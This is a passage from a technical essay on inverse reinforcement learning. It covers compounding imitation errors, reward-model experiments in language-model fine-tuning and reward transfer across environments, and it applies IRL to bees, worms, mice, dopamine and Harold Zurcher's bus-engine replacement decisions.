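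*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that a copy of a softmax demonstrator is also enough to compare other policies by the demonstrator's own standards, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay fixed. In the two-state world, if the agent starts in A, always heading for B is worth 20 under the place reward and always heading for A is worth 0. Under the button reward, which is only the logarithm of the copied policy, they are worth about −1.3 and −21.3. The difference is 20 under both rewards. An observer can therefore work out how much the agent would lose by acting differently in the same world without knowing which reward is correct.

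### Errors that compound

A copy learns only from the states that the demonstrator reached, but it has to act in the states that its own actions lead to. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls this mismatch distributional shift. Imagine a copy of a careful driver that makes a mistake in 1 per cent of steps. One mistake takes the car towards the kerb, where the careful driver never went, so the copy has no example of how to steer back. If it never recovers, every later step is bad as well. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$ and a trip of $T$ steps, the expected number of bad steps is

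$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon T^2 \quad \text{when } \varepsilon T \text{ is small}$$

The copy loses about half a step over 10 steps and about two over 20, so doubling the length of the trip nearly quadruples the loss. Over 100 steps it loses 37, while a driver who made mistakes just as often but recovered at once would lose only one.

This is a worst case, and the benchmark scores suggest that mistakes do less harm in many tasks. Where they do more, one remedy is to ask the expert, if still available, what to do in the states the copy reaches by mistake. Another is to let the learner practise, so that it makes its own mistakes during training and something scores its attempts to recover.

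IRL provides such a score, but so does GAIL's classifier, which can't be used as a reward once training ends. Fu and colleagues note that when GAIL's learner matches the expert, the classifier outputs 0.5 for every state and action. Compounding errors are therefore a good argument for letting the learner practise, but a weaker one for knowing the reward.

### Is a reward really shorter?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses a maze to illustrate why a reward might be easier to learn than a policy. A program can learn the reward from just some routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall, marked as better than anything else, but to learn the policy it needs data that show the best direction in every cell.

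Abbeel and Ng tested the idea on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks. Each block had a one-in-ten chance of carrying a reward, so half a dozen numbers usually described the task, while a policy had to cover 16,384 squares. They compared IRL with three kinds of copying. The first repeated the expert's action in any square that appeared in the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned one rule for each block, either the expert's mix of actions there or its most common action. IRL came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the first kind of copying needed. The block rules never reached that level, because no single rule for a block was good enough.

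The test favoured IRL. The learner had the exact transition probabilities and a program that could solve the grid, and Abbeel and Ng had built the true reward from the same 64 blocks that the learner used as features. The first copier couldn't generalise from one square to the next, whereas a neural network might have been able to.

Abbeel and Ng also proved that the number of demonstrations their method needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states. This result makes the brevity claim exact, but the guarantee is very loose. For this grid, where no policy can be worth more than 100, it would take about ten million demonstrations to guarantee with 95 per cent confidence that the learner's policy was worth within 1 of the expert's.

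A reward is short partly because turning it into behaviour also takes a model of the world, or the world itself to practise in, and a good deal of computation. It may not be short at all if the observer allows every possible reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if the candidate rewards are the logarithms of the candidate policies, a standard form of IRL is equivalent to direct copying, however much data there is. Inferring a reward can require fewer demonstrations than copying only if the observer rules some rewards out, for example by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features.

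With that assumption, the same paper proves that IRL's error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Under earlier guarantees, it shrank only in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, so halving the error took four times the data. Foster and colleagues had already proved the same faster rate for copying in 2024, using a slightly different measure of error.

A learner can also benefit from a small set of possible rewards without working out which one is right. Suppose a question has thousands of correct answers and the demonstrator chooses among them in some intricate way. The learner may be unable to copy those choices or to infer the exact reward from the demonstrations. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) shows that the learner can still find a policy that scores well if there are few enough possible rewards.

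### A test on language models

Swamy and colleagues ran the most informative recent experiment on whether it helps to learn a reward first. It concerns fine-tuning, the stage at which developers adjust a trained language model to produce answers that people prefer. The data are pairs of answers, each marked to show which one a person preferred. Developers can train the language model directly on these pairs, or they can first fit a reward model that scores whole answers and then train the language model to score well. The rewards come from comparisons rather than demonstrations, so this isn't strictly IRL, but the choice between the two routes is the same.

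In theory, fitting a reward model first should be no better than training the language model directly on data about people's preferences, because a reward model can't contain more information about those preferences than the data used to fit it. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of rewards and training works perfectly. But developers of leading models still fit a reward model first, and earlier comparisons had found that this works better.

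To find out why, Swamy and colleagues trained models from the Pythia family to summarise text. Both routes started from the same model and used the same human preferences and training algorithm, direct preference optimisation. On the two-stage route, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. GPT-4o judged the results, and the two-stage route won by 10 to 12 percentage points. The gap stayed roughly constant as they varied the amount of data.

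Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result, so extra training text didn't seem to be the reason. Reward models much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries about as well as full-sized ones did, which suggests that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Swamy and colleagues propose that the first stage finds a simple reward, and that the second stage then has to search only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while direct training has to search among all policies.

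If this is right, the advantage should disappear whenever judging is no simpler than writing. Two experiments tested such cases. In the first, summaries were only two words long, and the two-stage route gained at most about one percentage point. The second replaced people's preferences with ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a reference summary. To judge by this score, one has to know the reference for every text, and anyone who knows it can write it out. In this case the reward model brought no improvement.

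These results support the brevity claim better than the grid did, because the reward model had no built-in advantage in size or data. But they come from one task and one family of models, and GPT-4o stood in for people in the two-word test. Swamy and colleagues also expect the gap to close with unlimited data, since enough examples would determine the right policy everywhere. On their account, brevity reduces the data needed to learn a policy, but that alone doesn't let us predict how an agent would behave in a different world.

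### What survives a change

The merging driver brakes when accelerating carries a one-in-ten chance of a near miss. If a longer ramp halves that chance, a copy of the driver's behaviour will still brake. An observer who knows the penalty $c$ for a near miss can work out that accelerating is now worth $7.55 - 0.045c$, compared with 6.2 for braking, so the driver will accelerate if $c$ is below 30. Arora and Doshi cite Russell for this argument and give a similar example, in which the noise in the transitions changes slightly.

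But the observer has only seen the driver brake, and so knows only that $c$ is at least 10. A driver with a penalty of 20 will switch to accelerating, and one with a penalty of 40 won't. The forecast therefore depends on how large $c$ is, which the observer can't determine from the old behaviour.

Most researchers had tested inferred rewards by training an agent on them in the original environment, where this problem can't show up. Fu, Luo and Levine liken the practice to "testing on your training set". Their own method splits the score that the classifier learns into two parts:

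$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

They keep $g$, the reward. The other part, $h$, acts as a potential and is meant to absorb any shaping that would otherwise end up in $g$. They prove that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant under the four conditions that Kang lists, which include a state-only reward, deterministic outcomes and a well-connected world. A world is well connected if all its states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. The links matter because a potential can remain in a state-only reward only if it is the same for every state the agent might enter next. If all the states are linked, the potential has to be the same everywhere, so it changes no choice in any world.

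The experiments, first published in 2017, used two simulated tasks. In the first, an agent learned to reach a goal by going round the left side of a wall. Fu and colleagues then moved the wall so that only the right side was open. In the second, a four-legged robot called the ant learned to run, and they then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table gives mean scores over five runs, and higher is better.

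| What the agent kept from training | Maze with the wall moved | Ant with two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|
| A policy copied with GAIL | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| An inferred reward for states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| An inferred reward for states only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| The true reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

With the state-only reward, the ant turned round and crawled on its two hind legs, a gait that nobody had demonstrated. With the state-action reward, it failed to move forward even though it had the same chance to practise in its new body, so practice alone doesn't explain the difference. The state-action reward was little better than the copy on the ant and slightly worse in the maze, where it sent the agent back along the blocked route.

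On the ant, the state-only reward closed only about half the performance gap between the copied policy and a policy trained on the true reward. An older adversarial method failed on both tasks even with a state-only reward, so the restriction isn't enough if the method learns poorly. The restriction also hurts performance when nothing changes. On the running robot, the state-only version of Fu and colleagues' method scored 892, less than half the unrestricted version's score.

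*f-IRL* (2020) reran the ant test with Fu and colleagues' code and couldn't match the score reported for the original method. With the paper's own method, the disabled ant did learn to crawl forward, using its two bad legs as supports. It seems safe to conclude that an inferred reward can carry over to a damaged body, but the figure of 130 deserves less trust.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider an observer who has only one environment and no good reason to assume that the reward depends only on the state. Many methods use whichever reward the algorithm happens to return among those that fit the behaviour, although it may not be the right one, and in experiments they often fail to generalise. Guarding against the worst reward that fits is safer, but it can make the agent too cautious. Lazzati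 and Metelli prefer to average over the rewards that fit.

Averaging involves a hidden choice of how much weight each reward gets. They show that even drawing every entry of the reward at random between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others before anyone has watched the demonstrator. They correct for this and derive a formula for a single reward that produces the average policy in the new setting. This is a sensible default for a designer who has to deploy something, but a biologist can't use it to determine whether the two-state agent wants to be in B or just likes pressing those buttons.

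All three uses of IRL require predicting behaviour after the situation changes, but the cause of the change differs. A biologist can block a corridor or move the food, then watch whether the animal does what its inferred reward predicts. A designer puts a trained agent in situations that the demonstrations didn't cover, and may discover a mistake in the reward only when the agent acts on it. With an opponent, the observer's own plan often changes the situation, and records of earlier behaviour may not show what the opponent will do once that plan is under way.

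## Inferring what animals are after, from bees to mice

The first reinforcement learning models of animals didn't infer a reward. The modeller wrote one down, let a simulated animal learn from it, and compared the result with the real animal. Montague, Dayan and colleagues (1995) did this for foraging bees in *Bee Foraging in Uncertain Environments Using Predictive Hebbian Learning*. They built their model bee around a single neuron, patterned on a real one in the honeybee brain that responds to sugar. Its output is a prediction error, a measure of how much better or worse things have just turned out than the bee expected. In its usual form, the prediction error is

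$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $V$ is the bee's current estimate of each state's value. In flight there is no nectar, so the error depends only on whether the flowers coming into view look more promising than the last ones. The model bee tends to fly straight on when the error is high and to turn in a random direction when it is low. When it lands, it compares the nectar with what it expected from a flower of that colour, and moves its expectation part of the way towards what it found.

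Montague and colleagues assumed that the reward rises with the volume of nectar but gradually levels off (a saturating function). They compared their model with bumblebees that the biologist Leslie Real had tested on blue and yellow artificial flowers. Every blue flower held 2 microlitres of nectar. A third of the yellow flowers held 6 microlitres, and the rest were empty. Both colours averaged 2 microlitres, but the bees made about 85 per cent of their visits to blue flowers. The model bee also preferred the reliable colour, and it changed its preference when the colours swapped roles.

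A saturating reward explains this, but so does fast learning. If $n$ microlitres are worth $n/(n+2)$, for example, a blue flower is worth 0.5 and a yellow one only 0.25 on average. But the bee could also avoid yellow if the reward is simply the volume and it judges each colour by its latest visit. Two in three yellow flowers are empty, and after visiting one the bee expects nothing from yellow, so it stops visiting yellow flowers and never finds out that it was wrong. Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) showed in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* that simulated bees can avoid risk because of how they learn, without any saturating reward. The bee model's success is therefore weak evidence for the reward it assumed.

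### What a metre costs a bee

Ng and Russell had a different objection to the assumed reward. A real bee may weigh nectar against flight distance, time, and the danger from wind and predators, and its choices can show how much each one counts. Suppose that a bee prefers 5 units of nectar at 400 metres to 2 units at 100 metres, and also to 6 units at 600 metres. If its reward is the nectar minus a cost $c$ for each metre, then

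$$5 - 400c > 2 - 100c \;\Rightarrow\; c < 0.01, \qquad 5 - 400c > 6 - 600c \;\Rightarrow\; c > 0.005$$

So each metre of flight reduces the bee's reward by the equivalent of 0.005 to 0.01 units of nectar. That range is enough to predict some choices the bee has never faced. It should fly 500 metres for 8 units rather than 200 metres for 4, because the extra 300 metres reduce its reward by at most 3 units. A list of its past choices couldn't give this prediction, because neither flower is on it. The range doesn't settle whether the bee would fly 700 metres for 7 units rather than 200 metres for 4. That depends on whether $c$ is below 0.006, so an experimenter could usefully offer that pair next.

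These forecasts assume that twice the nectar is worth twice as much. With the saturating reward $n/(n+2)$, the same two choices imply a penalty per metre between about 0.00018 and 0.00071 on the new scale, and some forecasts change. A bee with the proportional reward will always choose 10 units at 900 metres over 5 units at 400 metres, but a bee with the saturating reward will do so only if its penalty per metre is below about 0.00024. The penalty also combines energy, time and exposure to predators, since all of them grow with distance. To separate them, the experimenter needs choices in which one varies without the others, such as two equally distant patches of flowers with a spider in one of them.

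Physiologists have done something similar with horses. As a horse speeds up, it changes from a walk to a trot and then to a gallop. In *Gait and the Energetics of Locomotion in Horses*, Hoyt and Taylor (1981) trained horses to hold a gait at speeds where they would normally change it, and measured their oxygen use. Each gait had a speed at which the horses used the least energy per metre. Left to themselves, the horses moved at close to these speeds and avoided the speeds in between, which took more energy per metre, as if they were minimising energy.

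In *A Mechanical Trigger for the Trot-Gallop Transition in Horses*, Farley and Taylor (1991) found that horses change gait to limit the force on their legs, not only to save energy. Their horses broke into a gallop when this force reached a certain level, which happened at a lower speed than the one that would save the most energy. Horses carrying weights changed gait at a lower speed still, but at about the same force. Galloping reduces the peak force, and with it the risk of injury.

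Both cost functions predict that a horse will trot at moderate speeds and gallop at high ones, so a rough record of its gaits on an ordinary day would fit either. Adding weights gave the researchers a second environment, which an observer also needed to distinguish the place reward from the button reward. Neither study used IRL, but an inferred reward has to pass the same kind of test before it counts as an explanation.

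### Worms on a temperature gradient

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long, remembers the temperature it was living at. It later heads for that temperature if it had plenty of food there, and avoids it if it starved. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, used IRL to work out how the worms do this.

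They raised worms at 20°C and put 80 to 150 at a time on an agar plate that was cooler at one end. The plates ranged from 14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C or 20 to 26°C, so that worms starting in the middle would have reason to move toward the warmer end, stay where they were or move toward the cooler end, respectively. A camera system tracked each worm for an hour.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then described the worm's state by two things it can sense, the temperature $T$ and its rate of change $dT$. Earlier recordings had shown that a pair of heat-sensing neurons called AFD respond to the rate of change. They left the worm's position out of the state because a worm has no map of the plate.

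They also needed a model of what a worm does when it isn't steering, which they call its passive dynamics. They assumed that it keeps crawling in roughly the same direction. Its temperature then goes on changing at about the same rate, give or take some noise. Steering away from this path costs the worm effort, so it does so only for the sake of a better state. The chance that it moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

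$$\pi(s'|s) \propto p(s'|s)\,e^{v(s')}$$

where $p$ describes the passive dynamics and $v$ is the value function. This is softmax choice with an allowance for what the body would have done anyway. If a passive worm were equally likely to end up slightly warmer or slightly cooler, and $e^v$ were three times as high for the warmer state, the worm would end up warmer 75 per cent of the time. Yamaguchi and colleagues call $e^v$ the desirability of a state.

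They then looked for the value function that made the recorded movements most probable, with a penalty for large differences between neighbouring states. In a simulation where they knew the true value function, this penalty cut the error on fresh data by 88 per cent. The reward follows from the values:

$$r(s) = v(s) - \log \sum_{s'} p(s'|s)\,e^{v(s')}$$

Under these assumptions the behaviour fits only one reward, because the passive dynamics are fixed in advance and the reward depends only on the state. But any mistake in the passive dynamics appears as a preference in the inferred reward. For example, a worm that pauses stays at a constant temperature wherever it is. The model has no pauses, so the inferred reward could wrongly include a preference for constant temperatures.

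| Worms | Where they went | Desirability function |
|---|---|---|
| Fed | Gathered around 20°C | Highest at a steady 20°C; favours warming when too cold and cooling when too hot; also favours staying at a constant temperature |
| Starved | Spread out, mostly into the cooler region | Lower at 20°C than nearby; ignores whether the worm is getting closer; still favours a constant temperature |
| Without AFD neurons | Towards the cold | Rises as the temperature falls; ignores the rate of change |
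| Without AWC neurons, also heat-sensing | As fed worms | Similar to fed worms |

Fed worms' preference for 20°C was already visible on the plates, and the inference added an account of how they get there. In an earlier model, the worms switched at 20°C from preferring warming to preferring cooling. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that fed worms combine the temperature with its rate of change, as a well-designed thermostat would, while starved worms use only the temperature. They drew these conclusions from the desirability function, which mixes what the worms like with how they reach it, and not from the reward.

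To test whether the worms use the rate of change, they divided the recordings into nine parts, fitted the model to eight and predicted the ninth, repeating this until each part had been predicted once. A model with both temperature and its rate of change predicted the worms' next states better than one with temperature alone ($p = 0.0002$). They also ran the method on 1,000 artificial recordings, made by scrambling the real ones to remove any strategy. The two patterns they had found in fed worms, heading for 20°C and keeping to a constant temperature, were stronger in the real data than expected by chance ($p < 0.001$ for each).

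The results with missing neurons are better evidence because they connect the inferred function to something outside the behaviour. Removing the AFD neurons removed the part of the function that depends on the rate of change, as earlier recordings would suggest. The match is imperfect because AWC neurons also respond to the rate of change, yet removing them made no visible difference. The method also missed the worms' sharp turns, which are brief and so contribute little data.

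### Thirsty mice in a labyrinth

Others have inferred rewards for rats in an open square, migrating seabirds and flocking pigeons, though modelling birds that respond to one another requires multi-agent methods. Most of the recent work is on mice, and much of it reuses one set of recordings that Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues published in 2021 in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*. Mice spent a night in a dark maze with 127 places and paths that fork six times. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could drink at one of the 64 dead ends, at most once every 90 seconds. Another ten had not been deprived of water, and their maze had no water.

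The thirsty mice learned the route to the water, which takes six correct decisions, after about ten successes. Yet they spent 90 per cent of their time in the maze exploring, and they kept exploring even when there was no reward to find. The mice were also hard to predict. The best models in Rosenberg and colleagues' study left about 1.24 bits of uncertainty per decision, compared with 1.58 bits for guessing between three exits. This is equivalent to narrowing three equally likely exits to about 2.4.

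A single fixed reward can't explain a mouse that runs to the water and then runs home. Ashwood and colleagues therefore let the reward change over time. They described it as a mixture of a few goal maps, each of which gives every place in the maze a number:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s)$$

Here $u_k$ is a goal map, and the weight $\alpha_{k,t}$ is how much that map counts at time $t$. The weights can change only slowly, because thirst and tiredness change slowly. The method uses softmax inference to estimate both the maps and the weights from the mice's movements. For a 20-step trip, two maps and their weights take 294 numbers, while a separate reward for every place and moment would take 2,540.

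Ashwood and colleagues selected trips that resembled one another, 200 from the thirsty mice and 207 from the others. They fitted the model to 80 per cent of the trips and tested it on the rest, which it predicted much better than two methods with a fixed reward. For the thirsty mice, the model found one map with a high reward at the water and another with a high reward at the entrance, where their home cage was. The water map had the most weight at first, but after about six seconds home became more rewarding. The model also found a home map for the other mice, but their second map, which Ashwood and colleagues call an "explore" map, rewarded many places throughout the maze and penalised the entrance.

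The model had no information about where the water was or which mice were thirsty, so these maps are a real finding. The timing is harder to interpret because all the trips in a group share the same weights, which depend only on the time since the mouse set off. Six seconds is roughly how long a mouse would take to reach the water at one decision per second, so the reward may change because the mouse has just had a drink, with elapsed time acting as a proxy for drinking.

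### Goals that switch

In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) replaced the slow drift with sudden switches. In their model, the mouse has one goal at a time and a fixed chance of changing to another at each step. The model predicted held-out trips better than Ashwood and colleagues' method for both groups of mice, and they concluded that goals probably change in steps. In their simulated test, their method did better even when both methods had only one goal, so it must also be better at fitting a reward, which may explain part of the improvement.

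Their method also leaves more of the reward undetermined. Because it allows a different reward for each action in each place, the data leave one number per place unknown, or 127 for each goal. Perhaps for this reason, they identify the labyrinth goals from the fitted policies and where those policies lead. They call one goal "thirsty" because its policy leads straight to the water, so they could have used the same label if their model had learned two policies and no reward.

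A mouse's next move can also depend on where it has just been. The water port gives nothing for 90 seconds after a drink, so a mouse that has just drunk has reason to leave. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, added memory by making the chance of switching goals depend on the mouse's location and letting the reward for being somewhere depend on the previous location. They used 238 stretches of 500 steps from the ten thirsty mice, without the earlier selection of similar trips, and held out a fifth of the stretches.

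Both kinds of memory improved the held-out predictions. The model found three goals, which Ke and colleagues call water, home and explore. Under the explore goal, the inferred reward was 1.0 for leaving the port, 0.4 for staying there and 0.7 for arriving from elsewhere. These values fit the way the port works, although the model was given no information about the 90 seconds. In a simulated grid with a port of the same kind, only the version with both kinds of memory recovered the true rewards accurately.

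Sudden switches may not suit every kind of behaviour. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) studies mice moving freely in a cage, filmed at 30 frames a second. It describes each moment as a blend of reusable movements, so it can represent a mouse turning and grooming itself at once. A small neural network recovered human labels of the behaviour more accurately from these blends than from the output of three other methods. This is consistent with the labyrinth results, since a mouse can settle on one destination and still combine several movements on the way there. Wang and colleagues didn't infer a reward for the free-moving mice, because they wanted to describe the structure of the behaviour, and a policy was enough for that.

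### Dopamine as a check

If an inferred reward is real, it should leave some trace in the brain. Dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from rewards, is the obvious place to look. In *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, Markowitz and colleagues (2023) filmed mice wandering around an empty arena while recording dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a part of the brain that helps select movements. Software divided the films into short recurring movements, called syllables, such as sniffing, grooming and running.

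Ke and colleagues applied their method to 159 of these recordings, each 300 syllables long. The state was the current syllable and the action was the next one. They found five goals, under which the inferred rewards correlated with the recorded dopamine at 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27. Adding memory to the reward made the held-out predictions slightly worse this time. The models with rewards also predicted better than models that only learned which syllable tends to follow which, and Ke and colleagues took this to mean that learning rewards is useful. But in this model a mouse can go from any syllable to any other, and each pair can have its own reward, so a reward equal to the logarithm of the transition probabilities can account for any pattern of transitions. Both kinds of model can therefore describe the same behaviour, and the difference in their scores probably comes from how they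 were fitted.

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first circulated in October 2025, compared inferred rewards with dopamine more closely. Dopamine varies even when the same two syllables occur in the same order, so they inferred a distribution of rewards for each pair of syllables. Across 159 sequences, the average inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with the average dopamine level. This was higher than for methods that infer a single number, but it accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation. The inferred distributions also had roughly the right shape, but this was partly built in, because Wu and colleagues had chosen a family of lopsided distributions knowing that dopamine signals are lopsided.

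It is also unclear that dopamine should match the reward. Yamaguchi and colleagues point to earlier evidence that dopamine signals a prediction error, the quantity that drove the model bee. For an agent that uses softmax choice, the expected prediction error for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)V(s') - V(s) = Q(s,a) - V(s) = \log \pi(a|s)$$

The last step follows from the softmax formula. So if a mouse chose by softmax, and its dopamine signalled the prediction error exactly, dopamine would match the button reward, which is only the behaviour rewritten as a reward. Dopamine would be higher for the syllables the mouse usually chooses next, whatever the mouse wanted. The prediction error is the true reward with a potential added, so it leads to the same choices. This could explain why Wu and colleagues report that a simulated agent given dopamine as its reward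 reproduced the mice's transitions.

A correlation with dopamine is therefore some evidence that the method has picked up something the brain registers, but it doesn't show which of the rewards that fit the behaviour is the mouse's own. A more useful test would be whether the inferred reward correlates with dopamine better than the logarithm of how often each transition happens. Wu and colleagues claim only to have found a distribution of rewards compatible with the behaviour under their assumptions.

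### Goals that change with learning

Most of these studies leave out learning. Ashwood and colleagues dropped each mouse's first 25 or so trips, and Ke and colleagues assumed that the mice already behaved optimally for their goals. In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to goals that either switch or change gradually with experience. They found that mice catching crickets switched between a small set of goals during a hunt. They also traced how the inferred rewards changed as mice learned a labyrinth with cues.

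Their models predicted held-out actions in both experiments and could also generate long stretches of behaviour that resembled the real animals'. Generating behaviour is the harder test because a model's mistakes can compound.

An inferred reward that changes during learning can be misleading, though. A mouse may want water just as much on the last day as on the first, and only have learned what the cues mean. If we assume that the mouse understood the maze all along, we have to attribute its improvement to a change in what it wants. One alternative is to infer how the animal learns. *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks* (2025) describes each mouse's decisions with a simple policy and uses a neural network to infer how that policy changes after every trial. On a large dataset of mice learning a sensory task, this method predicted the decisions of held-out mice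 better than standard reinforcement learning rules did, without inferring any reward.

### Habits, and rewards that fit too much

Some biologists would object that an animal may not be maximising any fixed reward. It may instead act out of habit or respond to whichever drive is strongest at the moment.

Habits are a serious problem for IRL, and psychologists have a good test for them. In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982), Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then put them off the pellets by making them ill after they ate some. When the rats returned to the lever, those that had earned 100 pellets in training pressed it less than before, while those that had earned 500 carried on pressing. An observer watching the training could have inferred that both groups liked sugar. Predictions based on that reward would have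 been right for the first group but wrong for the second, whose behaviour is better described by a reward for pressing the lever.

The usual way to account for shifting drives is to let the reward change over time, as the mouse studies do. This is reasonable because hunger and thirst change what food and water are worth to an animal, and models with changing rewards predict mouse behaviour better than models with fixed ones. But the more freely a reward can change, the more behaviour it can fit. If the reward could change completely at every step, any action could be explained by a reward that favoured it, and the model would rule nothing out.

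The labyrinth studies had to decide how many goals to allow, and they didn't all decide in the same way.

| Study of thirsty mice | How the reward changes | Goals reported | Effect of adding more goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues | Drifts slowly | 2 | The third map repeated the water map |
| Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues | Switches, with fixed chances | 2 | The better fit didn't justify the extra parameters |
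| Ke and colleagues | Switches, depending on location | 3 | The fourth goal split exploring into two similar maps |
| Sheng and colleagues | Switches, depending on the whole trip so far | 3 | Held-out predictions improved up to six goals, the most they tried |

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, used a small neural network with a memory to infer which goal a mouse has at each step. In held-out tests on the 238 long stretches, their model gave the mouse's actual move a typical probability of 52 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for Ke and colleagues' model (average log probabilities of −0.65 and −0.73). The typical probability was 42 per cent with one goal, 52 per cent with three and 59 per cent with six.

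They settled on three goals partly because the maze has only two obvious destinations, which leaves exploration as the third, and partly to compare their results with those of Ke and colleagues. They warn that goals beyond the true number split the behaviour into pieces that nobody can name. This was clearer when they tried the method on recordings of people steering a robot arm. The score rose steadily up to six goals, but from five onwards the extra goals picked out brief adjustments of the gripper. Testing on held-out data stops a model from fitting accidents of one recording, but it doesn't prevent this splitting. Small gripper adjustments occur in every recording, so a model that gives them their own goal does predict better.

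Sheng and colleagues' scores may also be too high. The network that assigns the goal at each step receives the mouse's location and action at that step. If the held-out scores use the same assignments, the model's input includes information about the action it has to predict. A model with four goals, one for each possible action, could then score perfectly even if those goals had nothing to do with what mice want. Ke and colleagues' score doesn't have this problem, because their model assigns a probability to each action from the steps before it, so the two scores may not be comparable.

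A study by Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues shows how an inferred goal can merely restate the behaviour it is meant to explain. They studied nine mice over 64 sessions in which one of two spouts gave water, and the spouts swapped whenever a mouse had clearly learned which one to use. Using their model, they inferred three goals. Under one, the mice stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that hadn't, and they chose correctly 86 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent overall. Under another, they switched spouts every time, regardless of reward, and chose correctly 56 per cent of the time. The researchers call this exploration, which is plausible, since it appeared mostly just after the spouts swapped. But as a reward, it amounts to a preference for switching sides, so it predicts only that the mouse will switch.

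One way to limit this freedom is to penalise each extra parameter. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues used a standard score that does this, and in the labyrinth it favoured two goals for both groups of mice. The penalty keeps the number of goals down, but it can't show that a goal is something the animal wants. Showing that requires the goal to predict what happens when an experimenter changes something the animal cares about.

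The comparison between thirsty and other mice can't separate wanting water from a habit of running to it, because the mice that weren't thirsty also had no water in their maze and so never had the chance to form the habit. A map with a high reward at the water port could fit either explanation. Letting a trained, thirsty mouse drink its fill just before it enters the maze would help to separate the two. The mouse should explore or stay at home if it had been running to the port because it wanted water, but should still go there if it had been running out of habit.

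## Inferring what people want when they err and hold false beliefs

People act from habit, as rats do, and they misjudge odds, forget things and put off what they meant to do. Most economists who infer rewards from choices assume that people do none of this. Their method has still produced useful forecasts. Their best-known study shows what an observer can learn by treating a person as a competent planner.

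### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher had to decide for every bus whether to keep the engine or put in a rebuilt one. A worn engine costs more to run and may fail with passengers aboard, but a replacement costs thousands of dollars. Other researchers had worked out the best replacement rule from known costs. Rust inferred the costs from Zurcher's decisions, writing that "I go backwards and infer the objective function". He did this eleven years before Russell posed the problem of IRL. Economists call such models dynamic discrete choice, because the person picks from a short list of actions and each choice affects later ones.

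Zurcher supplied maintenance records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. Rust's main analysis used 104 of the newer ones, which gave 8,156 monthly decisions and only 60 replacements. Across the whole fleet, engines had run for anything from about 82,000 to 387,000 miles when Zurcher replaced them, so he wasn't following a fixed mileage limit. Rust assumed that he also responded to things the records left out, such as a driver's report or a free service bay, and represented them by a random shock to the payoff of each action. The rest of the reward depends on the mileage $x$ since the last replacement:

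$$r(x,\text{keep}) = -c(x), \qquad r(x,\text{replace}) = -RC, \qquad c(0) = 0$$

Here $c(x)$ is the monthly running cost, including the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down, and $RC$ is the cost of a replacement. Rust assumed that a replacement costs the same at any mileage and measured running costs relative to those of a fresh engine. These assumptions serve the same purpose as the anchor action described earlier. With a fresh engine, keeping and replacing lead to the same future, so the log-odds of keeping over replacing equal $RC$.

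A program estimated the costs by guessing them, solving Bellman's equation for the best policy, calculating how probable Zurcher's decisions were under that policy, and guessing again. Each round took about four minutes on an IBM PC. The estimates are in units of the random shock, but we can convert them to dollars because Rust also knew what the engines cost. The table uses the version in which running costs rise linearly with mileage.

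| Buses | Actual cost of a replacement | Estimated $RC$ | Estimated rise in monthly running cost per 5,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models (1979–83) | $9,499 | 11.7 | 0.0048, or $3.91 |
| 1975 model | $7,513 | 10.1 | 0.0023, or $1.71 |
| All together | $8,062 | 9.8 | 0.0026, or $2.17 |

Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines about 57,600 miles earlier than the 1975 buses' engines, although each replacement cost a quarter more. The estimated running costs explain why, since they rose more than twice as fast for the newer buses.

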